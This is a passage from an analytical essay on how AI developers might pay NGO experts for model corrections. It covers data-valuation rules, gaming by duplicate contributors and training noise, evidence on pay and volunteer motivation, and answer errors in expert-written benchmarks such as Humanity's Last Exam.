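However, the standard calculation assumes a simple training procedure that developers rarely use. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared Shapley values under this procedure with those under Adam, a common alternative, and found a correlation of only about 0.06 for the same data and type of model. The paper's method for Adam tracks contributions almost perfectly and keeps about 95% of the normal training speed. But two developers could still train on the same corrections and owe the same clinic very different amounts because they used different training procedures, a choice the clinic never sees.

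The methods also differ in when the developer must choose the test. The developer can add questions after training if it uses retraining or influence functions. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) points out that calculating credit within a single run requires having the test before training starts. Fixing the test in advance is inconvenient when the law changes, but it prevents the developer from choosing questions after seeing which experts would be paid as a result.

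### Duplicates, splits and second names

A contributor who knows the rule can raise its pay without improving the model. If A submits its notice-period corrections again under a second name, there are three interchangeable contributors, each with a Shapley value of 3.33, and A collects 6.67 of the 10 points. With nine names, it would collect 9. A contributor can also gain by copying someone else. If A were the only clinic with these corrections, it would earn all 10 points, but a rival who copied them would get 5 of those.

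Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, simulated a market with eight contributors who each held sixty examples. A contributor who duplicated data under extra names raised her Shapley pay to 1.74 times the honest amount. Splitting her data among three names raised it to 1.60 times that amount. Both tactics lowered leave-one-out pay on average, though the results varied widely.

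They also prove that no rule can pay every registered name its exact Shapley value and never reward false names. The proof is essentially the last row of the table, where A must receive 5 under one name and 6.67 under two. Their remedy is to group near-identical examples and value each group once. This removed the gain from duplicates, but not the gain from splitting data into pieces with no examples in common. When the definition of "near-identical" was too loose, the remedy grouped unrelated contributors and raised the payoff from splitting even further, to 1.84 times the honest amount.

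The remedy works poorly for labour law because two honest lawyers who each write that the minimum is seven weeks under section 86(1)(b) will produce nearly the same text, and a similarity check would treat the two texts as copies. A developer that signs contracts with a few known NGOs can check identities instead. Even then, a union with twelve branches could truthfully register as one contributor or as twelve. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) proposes valuing each item of data separately and giving a group the sum of its items' values, so that the total doesn't depend on how contributors are grouped. Duplicates would still need a separate check.

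Some manipulation changes the data itself. In experiments for *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (2024), altered datasets inflated payments by 185% or more. Contributors can also misstate their costs. *From Fairness to Truthfulness* (Fan, Rotello and Karimireddy, 2025) studies a developer that asks sellers what their data costs them and uses the answers to decide how much to buy from each. If the developer then pays leave-one-out or Shapley values, a seller can gain by misreporting her cost, because her report also changes how much the developer buys from everyone else. The paper shows that the Myerson payment, an older rule from auction theory, makes honesty the best choice at the lowest price. This payment covers the reported cost plus a premium that depends on how much the developer would still have bought at higher prices. To use it, the developer has to know in advance how much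 each amount of data would improve the model, which seems optimistic for advice to couriers.

### Paying for each step forward

Order of arrival looks crude, but it resists most of these tricks. Zanolini and Le (2026), in *Who Moved the Frontier?*, study contests with a public scoreboard. Anyone can submit a change under any name, and a change that beats the best score becomes the version that everyone builds on. Under their per-step rule, which adapts an older proposal for prediction markets, a change that raises the score from a to b earns:

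Φ(b) − Φ(a)

Φ is a price curve that the sponsor publishes before the contest. At a constant $100 per point, A earns $1,000 for moving the model from 60 to 70. If A stops at 64 on the way, it earns $400 and then $600, for the same total. Using a second name for one of the steps doesn't change the total either. A rival who copies A's work and adds 0.01 points earns $1, and A keeps its $1,000. Zanolini and Le prove that, when scores are exact, price-curve rules are the only ones based on a step's start and end scores that nobody can exploit by splitting or merging steps. The proof assumes that contributors can stop at any intermediate score.

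Prizes for rank, which resemble the leaderboards that some volunteer projects use, do worse. Zanolini and Le replayed the record of a real computing contest and found that one participant could have taken both first and second prize in one period by using two names, winning $9,600 instead of $6,000.

The sponsor's choice of price curve still has a large effect on how the budget is divided. In a contest to train a language model faster, a constant price per second saved would have given 85% of the budget to the first ten of 91 steps, while a price based on the logarithm of training time would have given them 43%. A labour-law project would probably face the same choice, because early contributors can fix the common mistakes and leave the hard ones to others. The rule also rewards haste. If B's lawyers spend an extra month checking their corrections while A submits at once, B earns nothing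 for work of equal or better quality.

### Luck and the submission fee

In practice, two training runs on identical data can give different scores because training involves random choices, such as the model's starting values. If the developer trains the model once with a useless change and once without it, the version with the change will score higher about half the time.

Zanolini and Le tested this on a small language model. They renamed a variable in the training code, which cannot affect what the program computes, and submitted this change 20 times, each time against a fresh run of the original. The change passed a one-run check 8 times. At their price of $100 per thousandth of a unit of the score, it would have earned $8,480.

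If s is the standard deviation of the measured difference and λ is the price per point, a useless change earns an average of λs/√(2π), or about 0.4λs, per attempt. Suppose each score on the employment-law test has a standard deviation of one point. The difference between two scores then has a standard deviation of 1.41 points, so at $100 per point a worthless set of corrections earns an average of about $56 per submission.

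Zanolini and Le prove that if a payment rule never takes money back and pays for real improvements, it also pays something, on average, for useless changes. When noise is normally distributed, a useless change can produce any set of scores that a real improvement can, so a rule based only on scores can't pay for real improvements without sometimes paying for useless changes. More runs reduce the average payment for useless changes but cannot bring it to zero.

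The proposed solution is to charge contributors a fee for each attempt, at least equal to what a useless change would earn on average by luck. The developer uses one set of runs to decide whether to accept a change and fresh runs to calculate the payment, because the scores that got a change accepted are likely to be lucky ones. In a simulation with a $20,000 budget, a participant who submitted 100 useless changes received $16,707 on average when the payment was based on the original runs, and $6,172 when it was based on fresh ones. With fresh runs, a fee of $61.78 per attempt reduced the participant's average profit to about zero.

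The fee works only if the testers are honest and the sponsor knows how noisy a submission can be. When the useless changes were twice as noisy as planned, they made $10,036 despite the fee. Allowing for the noisiest setup in the experiments would have raised the fee to about $422, and an honest participant's two fees would then have taken about 84% of average earnings. The rule also doesn't cap total spending under noise, and the prize fund ended below zero in 35–42% of the simulated contests. The training runs used only one small model on one computer.

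Even a fair fee is hard on a small NGO. In the employment-law example, with one run on each side and fresh runs for payment, a worthless submission earns about $28 on average by luck, so that is the lowest adequate fee. Suppose a clinic submits corrections that truly improve the model by a tenth of a point. It can expect to earn about $32, slightly more than the fee, but on 72% of attempts it will receive nothing. A company that submits hundreds of changes can expect its gains and losses to average out, but a clinic with one set of corrections would probably lose its fee, which may come from a grant that forbids such a gamble. A developer that knows its contributors could drop the fee and limit how often each may submit, though it would then pay for some lucky results.

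### Credit for work that others build on

The per-step rule underpays corrections that mainly make later ones more useful. Suppose a clinic trains the model to check whether a courier is an employee, a worker or self-employed, which raises the score by one point. Three other clinics then add corrections on holiday pay, sick pay and dismissal. Each clinic's corrections raise the score by four points, but would have raised it by only one without the first clinic's work. At $100 per point, the first clinic earns $100, although nine of the next twelve points depend on its work. If its corrections had not raised the score on their own, the contest would have rejected them.

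Zanolini and Le prove that the obvious remedy, letting later contributors say whose work they used and paying the people they name, fails when contributors lose nothing by lying. The payment rule has to treat an honest contributor who names a stranger the same as a cheat who names her own second account. Naming someone must not reduce a contributor's own pay, or honest contributors will stay silent, and it must not increase the combined pay of a cheat's two accounts. Both conditions can hold only if the person named gains nothing. More generally, the person named can be paid at most what a contributor would lose by lying. For NGOs that loss may be substantial, since they sign contracts under their own names and have reputations to protect.

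Another possibility is a royalty based on measurements. The developer scores the model with both sets of corrections, with each set alone, and with neither. In the example, those scores are 5, 1, 1 and 0 points above the starting score, so combining the sets adds 5 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 3 points beyond what they add separately. If each later clinic passes half the value of those 3 points to the first clinic, it pays $150 and keeps $250, and the first clinic ends up with $550. This half share matches the Shapley value when contributions interact only in pairs.

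The measurement requires contributions that can be removed. In a contest to write mathematical proofs, Zanolini and Le tried to rebuild 24 later proofs without the earlier work those proofs used, and could not rebuild any of them. Corrections meet this requirement because a developer can delete any of them and still train a model. But noise affects all four scores, and by one estimate it would take 132 runs to detect an interaction worth 1% of the score. Copying also defeats the royalty. If the holiday-pay clinic includes a reworded version of the first clinic's corrections, removing the originals makes little difference to the scores, so the dependence goes undetected.

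### Rare cases and the author of the test

Labour law has many rules that matter a great deal to a few people. Suppose five questions in a test of 1,000 concern migrant couriers. A set of corrections that fixes all five raises the score by half a percentage point. If scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of one point, the developer needs about 31 runs with the corrections and 31 without them to reliably distinguish that gain from chance. A set that fixes fifty routine answers raises the score by five points, which the developer can usually detect with one run with the corrections and one without.

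Unusual clients can even make good data look harmful. Ghorbani and Zou valued medical data from 22 British health centres by how much it helped a model predict colon cancer. The data from Nottingham had a clearly negative value. The researchers suspected that the centre's patients were atypical, because the Nottingham data showed no significant difference in age, while older people in the population as a whole were more likely to develop the disease. Similarly, a legal clinic that serves migrant couriers could submit accurate corrections that lower a model's score on a test made up of office workers' questions.

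Small details of a test also affect credit. In *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, Shen, Yang and Liu (2026) found that adding random noise to the test data of simple classifiers consistently shrank the Shapley values of the training data towards zero.

Whoever writes the test on the courier's employment status also decides who gets paid. The same corrections could gain eight points on a test written by a union and lose six on one written by a delivery company. At $100 per point, the contributor would earn $800 under the union's test and nothing under the company's. Paying for measured improvement can therefore make the test writer's opinion look like a consensus among contributors.

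### Where measured credit works best

The case for measured credit is strongest where answers can be checked and the developer already has plenty of easy data, because the payments stop once the model has learned a rule. Measured credit can also be used to find mistakes. Ghorbani and Zou inspected three datasets, starting with the examples that had the lowest Shapley values, and found mislabelled examples sooner than with leave-one-out values. A developer could use the same ranking to decide which corrections a second lawyer should check, without basing payments on it.

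Some of the objections have partial answers. Because Shapley values add up across questions, the developer can set a separate budget for each subject, so that corrections about migrant couriers don't compete with corrections about notice periods for the same money. It can also measure the combined effect of each organisation's corrections instead of measuring each correction separately. In experiments for *ANML* (2026), methods that combined evidence on all of a contributor's data had a three- to fourfold advantage over methods that judged each item separately, perhaps because quality problems tend to affect everything a source submits. Corrections are also usually a small part of training, so repeating only the fine-tuning stage for twenty NGOs may be affordable.

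Fair prices may also benefit developers. *Fairshare Data Pricing via Data Valuation for Large Language Models* (2025) models a market in which underpaid contributors gradually leave. In the model, low prices benefit buyers in the short term, but over time buyers do better by paying prices that reflect the data's measured value. The assumption that underpaid contributors leave fits an NGO lawyer who has other uses for her time well, if she stays in the project for the money.

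Few developers seem to pay experts for measured improvement in a model. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) counts 24 major data deals, of which only seven compensate the people who created the data, and its example of expert pay is hourly rates. Royalties, which Tattle has also considered, are closer to measured credit. *MM-Food-100K* (2025) describes a system called Codatta that would share revenue among contributors to a collection of food images according to quality and use, but this design is not evidence that contributors earn much from royalties. The nearest working example may be Gauntlet, an open system that pays participants for helping to train a language model. According to Zanolini and Le, it measures how much each contribution lowers the model's loss, but bases payment on a rating built from many rankings because single scores are too noisy.

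## Experiments on pay, recognition and voluntary effort

The formal models assume that contributors respond to rewards in predictable ways. Psychologists and economists have tested this by offering different rewards to randomly chosen groups and comparing what the groups do. Much of their work concerns motivation crowding, in which a reward changes voluntary effort, often reducing it because payment displaces other motives. If civil society experts react this way, a union caseworker who has been contributing for free could contribute less once a developer starts paying her.

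### Small payments

*Pay Enough* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 1998) describes the two best-known experiments. In one, 160 students at the University of Haifa had 45 minutes to solve 50 problems from a university entrance test. Every student received 60 shekels for turning up, and some also earned 0.1, 1 or 3 shekels per correct answer (0.1 shekel was about three US cents). In the other, pairs of school pupils collected money for charity from door to door and were paid nothing, 1% or 10% of the amount they collected.

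| Task and payment | Average result | Barely tried |
|---|---|---|
| Test, no bonus | 28.4 correct | 6 of 40 students |
| Test, 0.1 shekel per answer | 23.1 correct | 11 of 40 students |
| Test, 1 shekel per answer | 34.7 correct | 0 of 40 students |
| Test, 3 shekels per answer | 34.1 correct | 0 of 40 students |
| Collection, no pay | 239 shekels | 3 of 30 pairs |
| Collection, 1% | 154 shekels | 9 of 30 pairs |
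| Collection, 10% | 219 shekels | 2 of 30 pairs |

The last column counts students with fewer than 16 correct answers and pairs who collected nothing. They account for much of the drop in performance under small payments. Excluding the students who scored below 16, the average score was 33.1 with no bonus and 30.7 with the smallest bonus, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

This evidence is well known but not strong. If small payments had no effect, gaps this large would still appear in about one experiment in ten, and researchers usually want that figure to be no higher than one in twenty. *Does the size of rewards influence performance in cognitively demanding tasks?* (Holst-Hansen and Bergenholtz, 2020) mentions a German experiment that used the same test and paid 0, 1, 5 or 50 euro cents per answer. The one-cent group did better than both the group with no bonus and the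 50-cent group.

Students' scores also varied more within payment groups than between them. In a reanalysis quoted by Decision Science News, the medians of the four Haifa groups differed by at most 13 answers. Within each of the two best-paid groups, the best and worst students were 34 answers apart. A developer's choice of lawyer may therefore matter more than the size of the lawyer's bonus.

The students with "no bonus" still received a flat fee, so the test most closely resembles paying a salaried lawyer a fixed amount for a session, with or without a token sum per accepted correction. Unpaid activists are more like the pupils. Neither experiment paid an organisation, so they provide little evidence about a clinic that receives a grant and asks its staff to do the work.

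### Paying blood donors

Blood donation is a better test of crowding out, because donors in many countries already give without pay. The British social researcher Richard Titmuss argued in 1970 that paying for blood would lower its quality and waste money. Later writers often credited him with also predicting that fewer people would give.

Mellström and Johannesson, in *Crowding Out in Blood Donation*, tested whether payment makes people less willing to become blood donors. They invited 262 students in Gothenburg who were not yet donors to take the health examination that Swedish donors must pass. One group was offered no payment, a second was offered 50 kronor (about $7), and a third could either keep the 50 kronor or give it to a children's cancer charity. In the unpaid group, 43% agreed to take the examination, compared with 33% of those offered payment and 44% of those who could donate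 it. The differences were not statistically significant.

Among women the shares were 52%, 30% and 53%, and those differences were significant. About a third of the men agreed in every group. But the researchers had not planned to compare men and women, and they acknowledge that the study had limited power to detect effects in subgroups. Even without splitting the results by sex, a study would need about 370 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 43% to 33%.

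*Incentivizing Blood Donation* (Niza, Tung and Marteau, 2013) reviewed seven randomised studies with 93,328 participants and could combine the results of five. People offered a reward had 22% higher odds of donating, but the margin of error ranged from 9% lower to 63% higher. Larger studies did not reproduce the difference between women and men.

The economist Mario Macis reads the evidence more favourably. He and two colleagues reviewed field studies of actual blood donors in four countries, including studies without randomisation, and found that 18 of 19 rewards increased donations. The exception was a free cholesterol test. The count does not show the average effect, and some of the studies were their own. According to both reviews, though, rewards do not generally reduce the supply of blood.

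Non-cash rewards may also take time to work. According to HealthDay (2026), a Chinese policy that gave donors perks such as free bus travel increased donations by 3.55% by the end of its second year and 7.70% by the end of its fifth. The evaluation covered 26 provinces, so other changes during those years could account for part of the increase.

There is little evidence on how incentives affect the quality of donated blood, which only two studies in the review by Niza and colleagues measured. Gift cards and lottery tickets made no difference, while the offer of a free cholesterol test led blood banks to reject slightly more donations. Macis points out that blood drives usually reward people for turning up, whether or not they give blood, which leaves donors with less reason to hide an illness. A developer could likewise pay experts for a session even if they decide they don't know enough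 to answer the question.

Giving blood is only partly comparable to legal work. A donor can't give blood carelessly, and a laboratory can test it afterwards, but no test will reveal that a lawyer rushed an answer about couriers.

### Higher pay and better work

Pay generally has a small effect on performance. In *Financial Incentives and Performance*, Cala, Havranek and colleagues (2022) collected 1,568 estimates from 44 economics studies of work, games, school grades and prosocial behaviour. After they corrected for publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to favour striking results, the effect in field experiments was close to zero. In laboratory experiments the correlation between pay and performance was 0.07, so pay explained about half a percent of the variation in performance that other factors did not explain.

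These averages give a developer little reason to expect that a bonus will make lawyers more careful, or to fear that it will ruin their work. However, the average effect could be near zero even if a bonus helps some people on a project and puts off others.

Holst-Hansen and Bergenholtz ran a cleaner test of bonus size, with an analysis plan published in advance. They gave 149 people at a Danish university ten minutes each of sums and anagrams, and paid either 2 or 10 kroner per correct solution. The higher rate had no significant effect on the number of correct solutions or on how hard people said they had tried. The study was large enough to detect a modest effect but could have missed a small one. It also tested students on puzzles with right answers, so it is more informative about factual questions, such as those on notice periods, than about questions of judgment, such as those on couriers.

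### When the payments end

Many projects have funding for a year and hope that contributors will stay afterwards. In psychology's standard test of crowding, researchers similarly pay people for an enjoyable task and then withdraw the pay. In *If You Pay a Mouse To Eat a Cookie*, the economist Brigitte Madrian interviews Constança Esteves-Sorenson about such an experiment, which Esteves-Sorenson ran with Robert Broce. Volunteers tasted and rated cookies for what they believed was ordinary market research. Some earned 75 cents per cookie in the first session and learned at the start of the second that the pay had ended. A control group was never paid.

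In the first session, the paid group rated 62% more cookies than the control group and worked 29% faster. In the second, it still rated slightly more, but Esteves-Sorenson and Broce found suggestive evidence that its ratings had become sloppier, which they compare to workers retaliating when an employer disappoints them. A developer that only counted submissions would miss such a decline. A third group knew in advance that only the first session would be paid, and its performance did not suffer either. Announcing when a budget will end costs a developer nothing, so it seems a sensible precaution even on this evidence.

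Esteves-Sorenson and Broce reviewed more than 100 earlier tests of pay for enjoyable tasks. The typical sample was 15 people, and no test reported all three of output, speed and time spent. Someone who solves the same number of puzzles in less time looks less motivated if judged by time spent, but more productive if judged by speed.

Health research offers some reassurance about retention. *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?* (2013) describes a review of 19 studies in which people were paid to stop smoking. More of them quit while the payments lasted, and afterwards they did no worse than people who had never been paid. Smokers quit largely for their own benefit, though, so blood donors are probably a better comparison for activists. Charness, Cobo-Reyes and colleagues (2025) found that rewarding blood donation with matching gifts reinforced later donation, especially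 among people who had already donated when a reward was offered.

### Awards on Wikipedia

Recognition costs less than pay, and it is easy to study on Wikipedia because the site records every edit. Editors there can thank each other for good work with small badges called "barnstars". In *Experimental Study of Informal Rewards in Peer Production*, Restivo and van de Rijt (2012) gave barnstars to a random selection of the most productive 1% of editors. The award increased productivity by 60% compared with the control group, and recipients were six times as likely to receive further barnstars from other editors.

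In a follow-up study, *No Praise without Effort* (2014), Restivo and van de Rijt gave awards to editors at several levels of activity. Only the most productive editors did more work afterwards, and less active editors who received an award were less likely to stay.

Jana Gallus found a more encouraging result for newcomers in *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards* (2017). From about 4,000 new editors of the German-language Wikipedia, she randomly chose some to receive a purely symbolic award. The award increased the share still active the following month by about 20%, and some of the effect lasted for a year. The experiments used different awards in different communities, so they can't show why one group of occasional editors left and another stayed.

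These studies measure how much people edited and how long they stayed. They provide little evidence about the quality of the edits. A lawyer who wins a badge for fifty corrections may submit fifty more that add little, such as repeated corrections about notice periods.

The findings apply most directly to unpaid activists who work together in public and can see each other's contributions. A badge from strangers may add little to the professional reputation a salaried lawyer already has. Some NGOs might not even want recognition. A union that campaigns against surveillance by employers, for example, may not want an AI company to publish its name on a list of top contributors.

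### Crowd workers and raters

Developers have long paid crowd workers small fees to make simple judgments online. In 2009 Winter Mason and Duncan Watts varied the fee on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a major marketplace for this work, and let people stop whenever they liked. Better-paid workers completed more tasks. But Holst-Hansen and Bergenholtz note in their review that a tenfold increase in pay had no significant effect on quality. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could measure quality separately from quantity.

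Someone who lives on per-task fees has a reason to do more tasks when the fees rise. An NGO lawyer with a full caseload may not have time for more, and a clinic on a fixed grant would first have to take staff off other work.

In *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (2011), Aaron Shaw, John Horton and Daniel Chen looked for incentives that improve quality. They asked crowd workers factual questions about a website and randomly assigned them to a range of financial and social incentives. Most had weak effects. Accuracy improved when workers had to think about how others would answer and stood to gain or lose money as a result. One of these schemes was based on the Bayesian truth serum, which rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. But few workers are likely to have understood the formula, so the instructions may have improved accuracy just by making them think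 harder. The experiment is therefore better evidence for asking people how others would answer than for the payment formula.

Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Dražen Prelec tested the truth serum on a more relevant group, professionals, in *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices with Incentives for Truth Telling* (2012). They surveyed more than 2,000 psychologists about their own research misconduct and promised everyone a donation to charity. For a randomly chosen group, the size of the donation depended on a truth-serum score. In that group, 1.7% admitted to falsifying data, compared with 0.6% of the others. If nobody confesses to fraud they didn't commit, the higher figure is more accurate, though it is based on few confessions.

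The same payment would suit a salaried lawyer whose employer doesn't allow outside income. However, the psychologists knew whether they had falsified data and only had to decide whether to admit it, whereas a lawyer who writes about couriers may be honest and still give a one-sided answer.

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) studied how well people answer exam questions with and without a chatbot, and compared pay with and without a bonus in two small pilots. The first paid 100 participants $5 each for the whole task. The second paid 60 participants the same plus a bonus of $0.10 per correct answer, up to $1.30. Accuracy was three percentage points higher with the bonus, and conversations with the chatbot were slightly longer.

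Chang and colleagues broke the results down by subject, model and type of answer, and accuracy was higher with the bonus in 19 of 27 combinations. The 27 results are not independent, because the same participants contributed to several combinations. The researchers also did not randomise people between the pilots, which ran at different times. The comparison is good enough for their purpose, which was to check that the bonus did not lead people to cheat with outside tools, but it can't establish that the bonus caused the improvement. The questions also had published answers, as the question about notice periods does.

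### Contributors with a cause

*A Field Experiment on Incentives for Prosocial Tasks*, by Ashraf, Bandiera and Jack, tests incentives in a setting closer to the work of an NGO. A public health organisation in Zambia recruited hairdressers and barbers to sell condoms, and the researchers randomly assigned them a standard volunteer contract, a small commission, a large commission or stars on a public display. The stars led to more sales than either commission or the volunteer contract.

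The experiment with hairdressers is good evidence that recognition can outperform money in work for a cause. But the hairdressers had their own businesses and sold condoms on the side, and the organisation could track their work by counting sales. A legal clinic has no similarly simple way to measure the quality of an answer.

Rewards might also be riskier for people who care more. *Don't pay the highly motivated too much* (Dorner and Lancsar, 2023) starts from the prediction that rewards are more likely to crowd out motivation when it is high to begin with. On that view, a fee is more likely to weaken the motivation of an activist who joined to help couriers than that of a lawyer who sees the project as another assignment. There is some evidence of crowding out among charity donors. *Demotivating incentives and motivation crowding out in charitable giving* (Chao, 2017) found that offering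 a thank-you gift reduced donations, and a 2024 replication succeeded.

Paying a charity instead of the contributor may avoid the problem, as the results for Swedish women suggest. Developers probably don't need to let contributors choose what the donation is for. In *Earmarking donations to boost study participation?*, Raff, Böhm and Fuchs (2025) invited 6,711 psychology academics to complete a survey in return for a $5 donation. Offering them that choice did not significantly increase participation.

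### A trial with NGO professionals

None of these experiments randomised rewards among NGO lawyers or caseworkers. A fairly small trial could show whether a bonus for accepted corrections changes the quality of their work.

Each contributor would correct the same ten model answers, five on questions like the notice period and five on questions like the courier's status. Half would receive a flat £200, and the other half £60 plus £20 for each accepted correction, which also comes to £200 if reviewers accept seven. Matching the expected pay separates the effect of the bonus from the effect of more money. Two reviewers with different outlooks would judge every correction without knowing how its author was paid. The main outcome would be the share of the ten that both accept.

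If contributors' scores have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the trial needs 63 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference. Colleagues talk to each other, so the researchers should assign whole organisations to a payment scheme. If each organisation supplies three people whose scores are slightly correlated (0.1), the trial needs 26 organisations per group, or 156 people in total. Their fees would come to about £31,000.

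The cookie experiment suggests that taking a payment away can itself affect quality, which is a reason not to try both schemes on every person, although that would be cheaper. In a third group of 26 organisations, the £200 per contributor could go to the NGO as a grant, an arrangement the existing experiments don't test. Afterwards, everyone could choose further questions on the same terms, to test whether the bonus leads people to pick easy ones.

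Such a trial could not show how pay affects who joins, because everyone would have agreed to take part before learning their terms. To measure that effect, a developer would have to randomise the pay offered in the invitation. Detecting a fall in acceptance as large as the one in Gothenburg would take about 370 invitations per group, and more if several went to the same organisation.

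## Records of expert datasets built with wages, prizes and bonuses

Until someone runs such a trial, the closest evidence comes from projects that have rewarded experts for writing or checking difficult questions for language models. Several have published their rules, and outsiders have reviewed one large dataset and counted its mistakes. Developers use most of these datasets to test models rather than train them, but the datasets' makers had the same problem as a developer who hires a labour lawyer, because they had to reward work they could not easily check.

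### Prizes for questions that models fail

The best-known project is Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, ran with Scale AI, a company that sells training data. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 50 best questions earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500 each, for a total of $500,000. Contributors of accepted questions could also become co-authors of the paper.

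The system rejected any question that leading models answered correctly, before a reviewer saw it. Contributors made about 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 reached human reviewers, and the published test has 2,500 questions.

The prize money was only about $7 per attempt, so authorship was probably the larger reward for most people. The incentives also differ slightly, since authorship encourages contributors to get one question accepted and prizes encourage them to impress the reviewers.

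Phan and colleagues did not expect those reviewers to spend more than five minutes verifying a rationale, the contributor's explanation of the answer. The limit is understandable, because reviewing 13,000 questions once for five minutes each takes about 1,100 hours, and spending an hour on each would take 13,000. Five minutes is enough to look up a notice period, but not to check a claim about an enzyme against the literature or read the case law on couriers. The project did ask for questions about law to be limited to a specific time, which helps when the rules change.

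### How a wrong answer passes the filter

Suppose a lawyer confuses the British and Irish rules and submits the question about the employee in Leeds with four weeks as the answer. Good models reply that the minimum is seven weeks, so the system marks them all wrong and counts the question as difficult. If a colleague submits the same question with the right answer, the system rejects it as too easy.

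The effect can be large even if contributors rarely make mistakes. Say 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong answer key, and the models answer 85% of the other 950 correctly. The filter keeps about 143 sound questions. It also keeps all 50 faulty ones if no model makes the same mistake as the question's author. The share of faulty questions then rises from 5% to 26%. The 5% is invented, but the filter in this example keeps 19% of all questions, about the same share as in Humanity's Last Exam. Reviewers who catch half of the faulty questions would reduce the faulty share to 15%.

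The problem gets worse as models improve. If they answer 95% of the sound questions correctly, only about 48 of those remain, and half of the questions the reviewers see are faulty.

Ambiguous questions get through in much the same way. If the models reply that a courier's status depends on the contract, the system counts this as a failure whether the answer key calls the courier self-employed or a worker.

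Each correction in a dataset begins with an expert's claim that a model was wrong, and that claim may be mistaken. A developer that pays $20 for each reported error will buy some mistaken claims along with the real errors, and the mistaken share will grow as the model improves.

An older test, GPQA, used a reward that reduces this risk. GPQA paid science experts about $95 an hour, much of it in bonuses. A question's author earned more if other experts answered it correctly and skilled people from other fields did not. An author with a wrong answer key would usually earn less, because the other experts would disagree with her. Like any payment for agreement, though, this reward is less useful for the courier question.

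### Three estimates of the error rate

FutureHouse, a laboratory that builds AI tools for science, audited the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam in 2025. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the laboratory combined human review with AI analysis and found that about 29% of the questions had incorrect or misleading answers according to published research. FutureHouse then released a vetted subset of 149 questions.

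*Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the result as 29 ± 3.7%. If the 3.7 points are one standard error, which would fit a sample of about 150 questions, the 95% range is wider, from about 22% to 36%.

An answer can also conflict with the literature without being wrong. The specialist who wrote it may know that a published result failed in later work, or may have in mind a special case that textbooks ignore. Such disagreements are more likely here than in a school exam because the project invited questions at the edge of human knowledge. But a test with a single answer key has to be defensible to other specialists, so a question that contradicts the published evidence without explaining why is a poor one.

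The organisers' audits produced lower figures. Phan and colleagues report that experts disagreed with 15.4% of answers overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The figure rises to 25% if one dissenting reviewer is enough to count a question as disputed. Part of the gap between the organisers' figures and FutureHouse's may therefore come from the rule for counting disagreement.

It is not obvious whether one reviewer's objection should be enough to reject a question or whether a majority should have to object. If three reviewers each independently object to 5% of sound questions by mistake, at least one of them will object to about 14% of those questions. A majority rule wrongly rejects under 1% of them. But a majority would also overrule the one lawyer in ten who knows about the new qualifying period for unfair dismissal.

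The organisers responded with HLE-Rolling, a version that they can keep correcting. For *HLE-Verified* (2026), other researchers judged the test's questions, answers and rationales separately. Among the items they had identified as problematic, most questions were well posed, but only about half of the answers were fully valid, and invalid rationales outnumbered valid ones. They also marked a substantial share of each component as uncertain. These figures apply only to the problematic items, not to the whole test.

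The poor rationales matter more for training than for testing. A test uses only the final answer, so it can still measure a model when the explanation is bad. A developer that fine-tunes on the explanation would also teach the model the bad reasoning. In the notice-period case, a lawyer could reach seven weeks by correctly rounding seven and a half down, or by misreading the contract in a way that would give the wrong answer for the next client.

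### Whether the prizes caused the errors

Jin and colleagues argue that incentives were the structural cause of these errors. They say contributors had a reason to stump the models, while reviewers had no reason to work harder than the rules required. Reviewers then fell into "lazy consensus", in which both approve a doubtful question because they lose nothing by doing so. This is plausible, but no audit tested it. Auditors measured how many answers were wrong and did not compare contributors who worked for different rewards.

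The filter alone could explain much of the error rate. In the example above, it raises the share of faulty questions from 5% to 26%, even though contributors behave the same way with or without a prize. Hard questions are also easier to write incorrectly. Tests that offered no prize for difficulty contain errors too. MMLU, an older test compiled from existing exams and study materials, has an estimated error rate of 6.5% overall and more than 50% in several subjects.

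A prize could still have increased errors by attracting people willing to submit questions with doubtful answers, or by encouraging contributors to keep rewording a question until the models failed it. To measure this, a project would have to offer the prize to a random half of its contributors and audit a sample of everyone's questions before testing them on the models. A difference in error rates between the halves in that audit would come from the prize, and any further rise in errors among the questions that the models failed would come from the filter.

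If the filter caused most of the errors, smaller prizes would save money without making the answers much more accurate. A developer would do better to have a second expert answer each question without seeing the answer key, and to spend most of its checking time on questions where several models agree on an answer that differs from the contributor's.

### A bonus for the better of two reviewers

Jin and colleagues tried to improve the reviewers' incentives in their own test, KINA, which has 899 questions in 261 disciplines. At least three of five leading models must answer a question incorrectly before two reviewers examine it independently. Both reviewers receive a base wage, and the one whose review scores higher for quality receives a bonus if that score meets a minimum.

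The size of the bonus depends on how much care costs the reviewer and how much it improves her chance of winning. Suppose a careful review takes extra time worth $30 to her, and her chances of winning are as follows:

| | Other reviewer is careless | Other reviewer is careful |
|---|---|---|
| She is careful | 70% | 48% |
| She is careless | 30% | 23% |
| Gain from care | 40 points | 25 points |

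The chances in a match don't add up to 100% because sometimes neither reviewer reaches the bar. Two careless reviewers miss it 40% of the time in this example. The bar therefore makes it less profitable for both to do a poor job and let luck decide who gets the bonus.

If ΔC is the extra cost of care and Δp_min is the smaller of the two gains, care is always the better choice when:

B > ΔC / Δp_min

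Here the bonus must exceed $30 / 0.25 = $120. With a $150 bonus, taking care against a careful opponent earns her another $37.50 on average, which is $7.50 more than it costs. If the scores were so noisy that care improved her chances by only two percentage points, the bonus would have to exceed $1,500, and if care made no difference to the scores, no bonus would be large enough.

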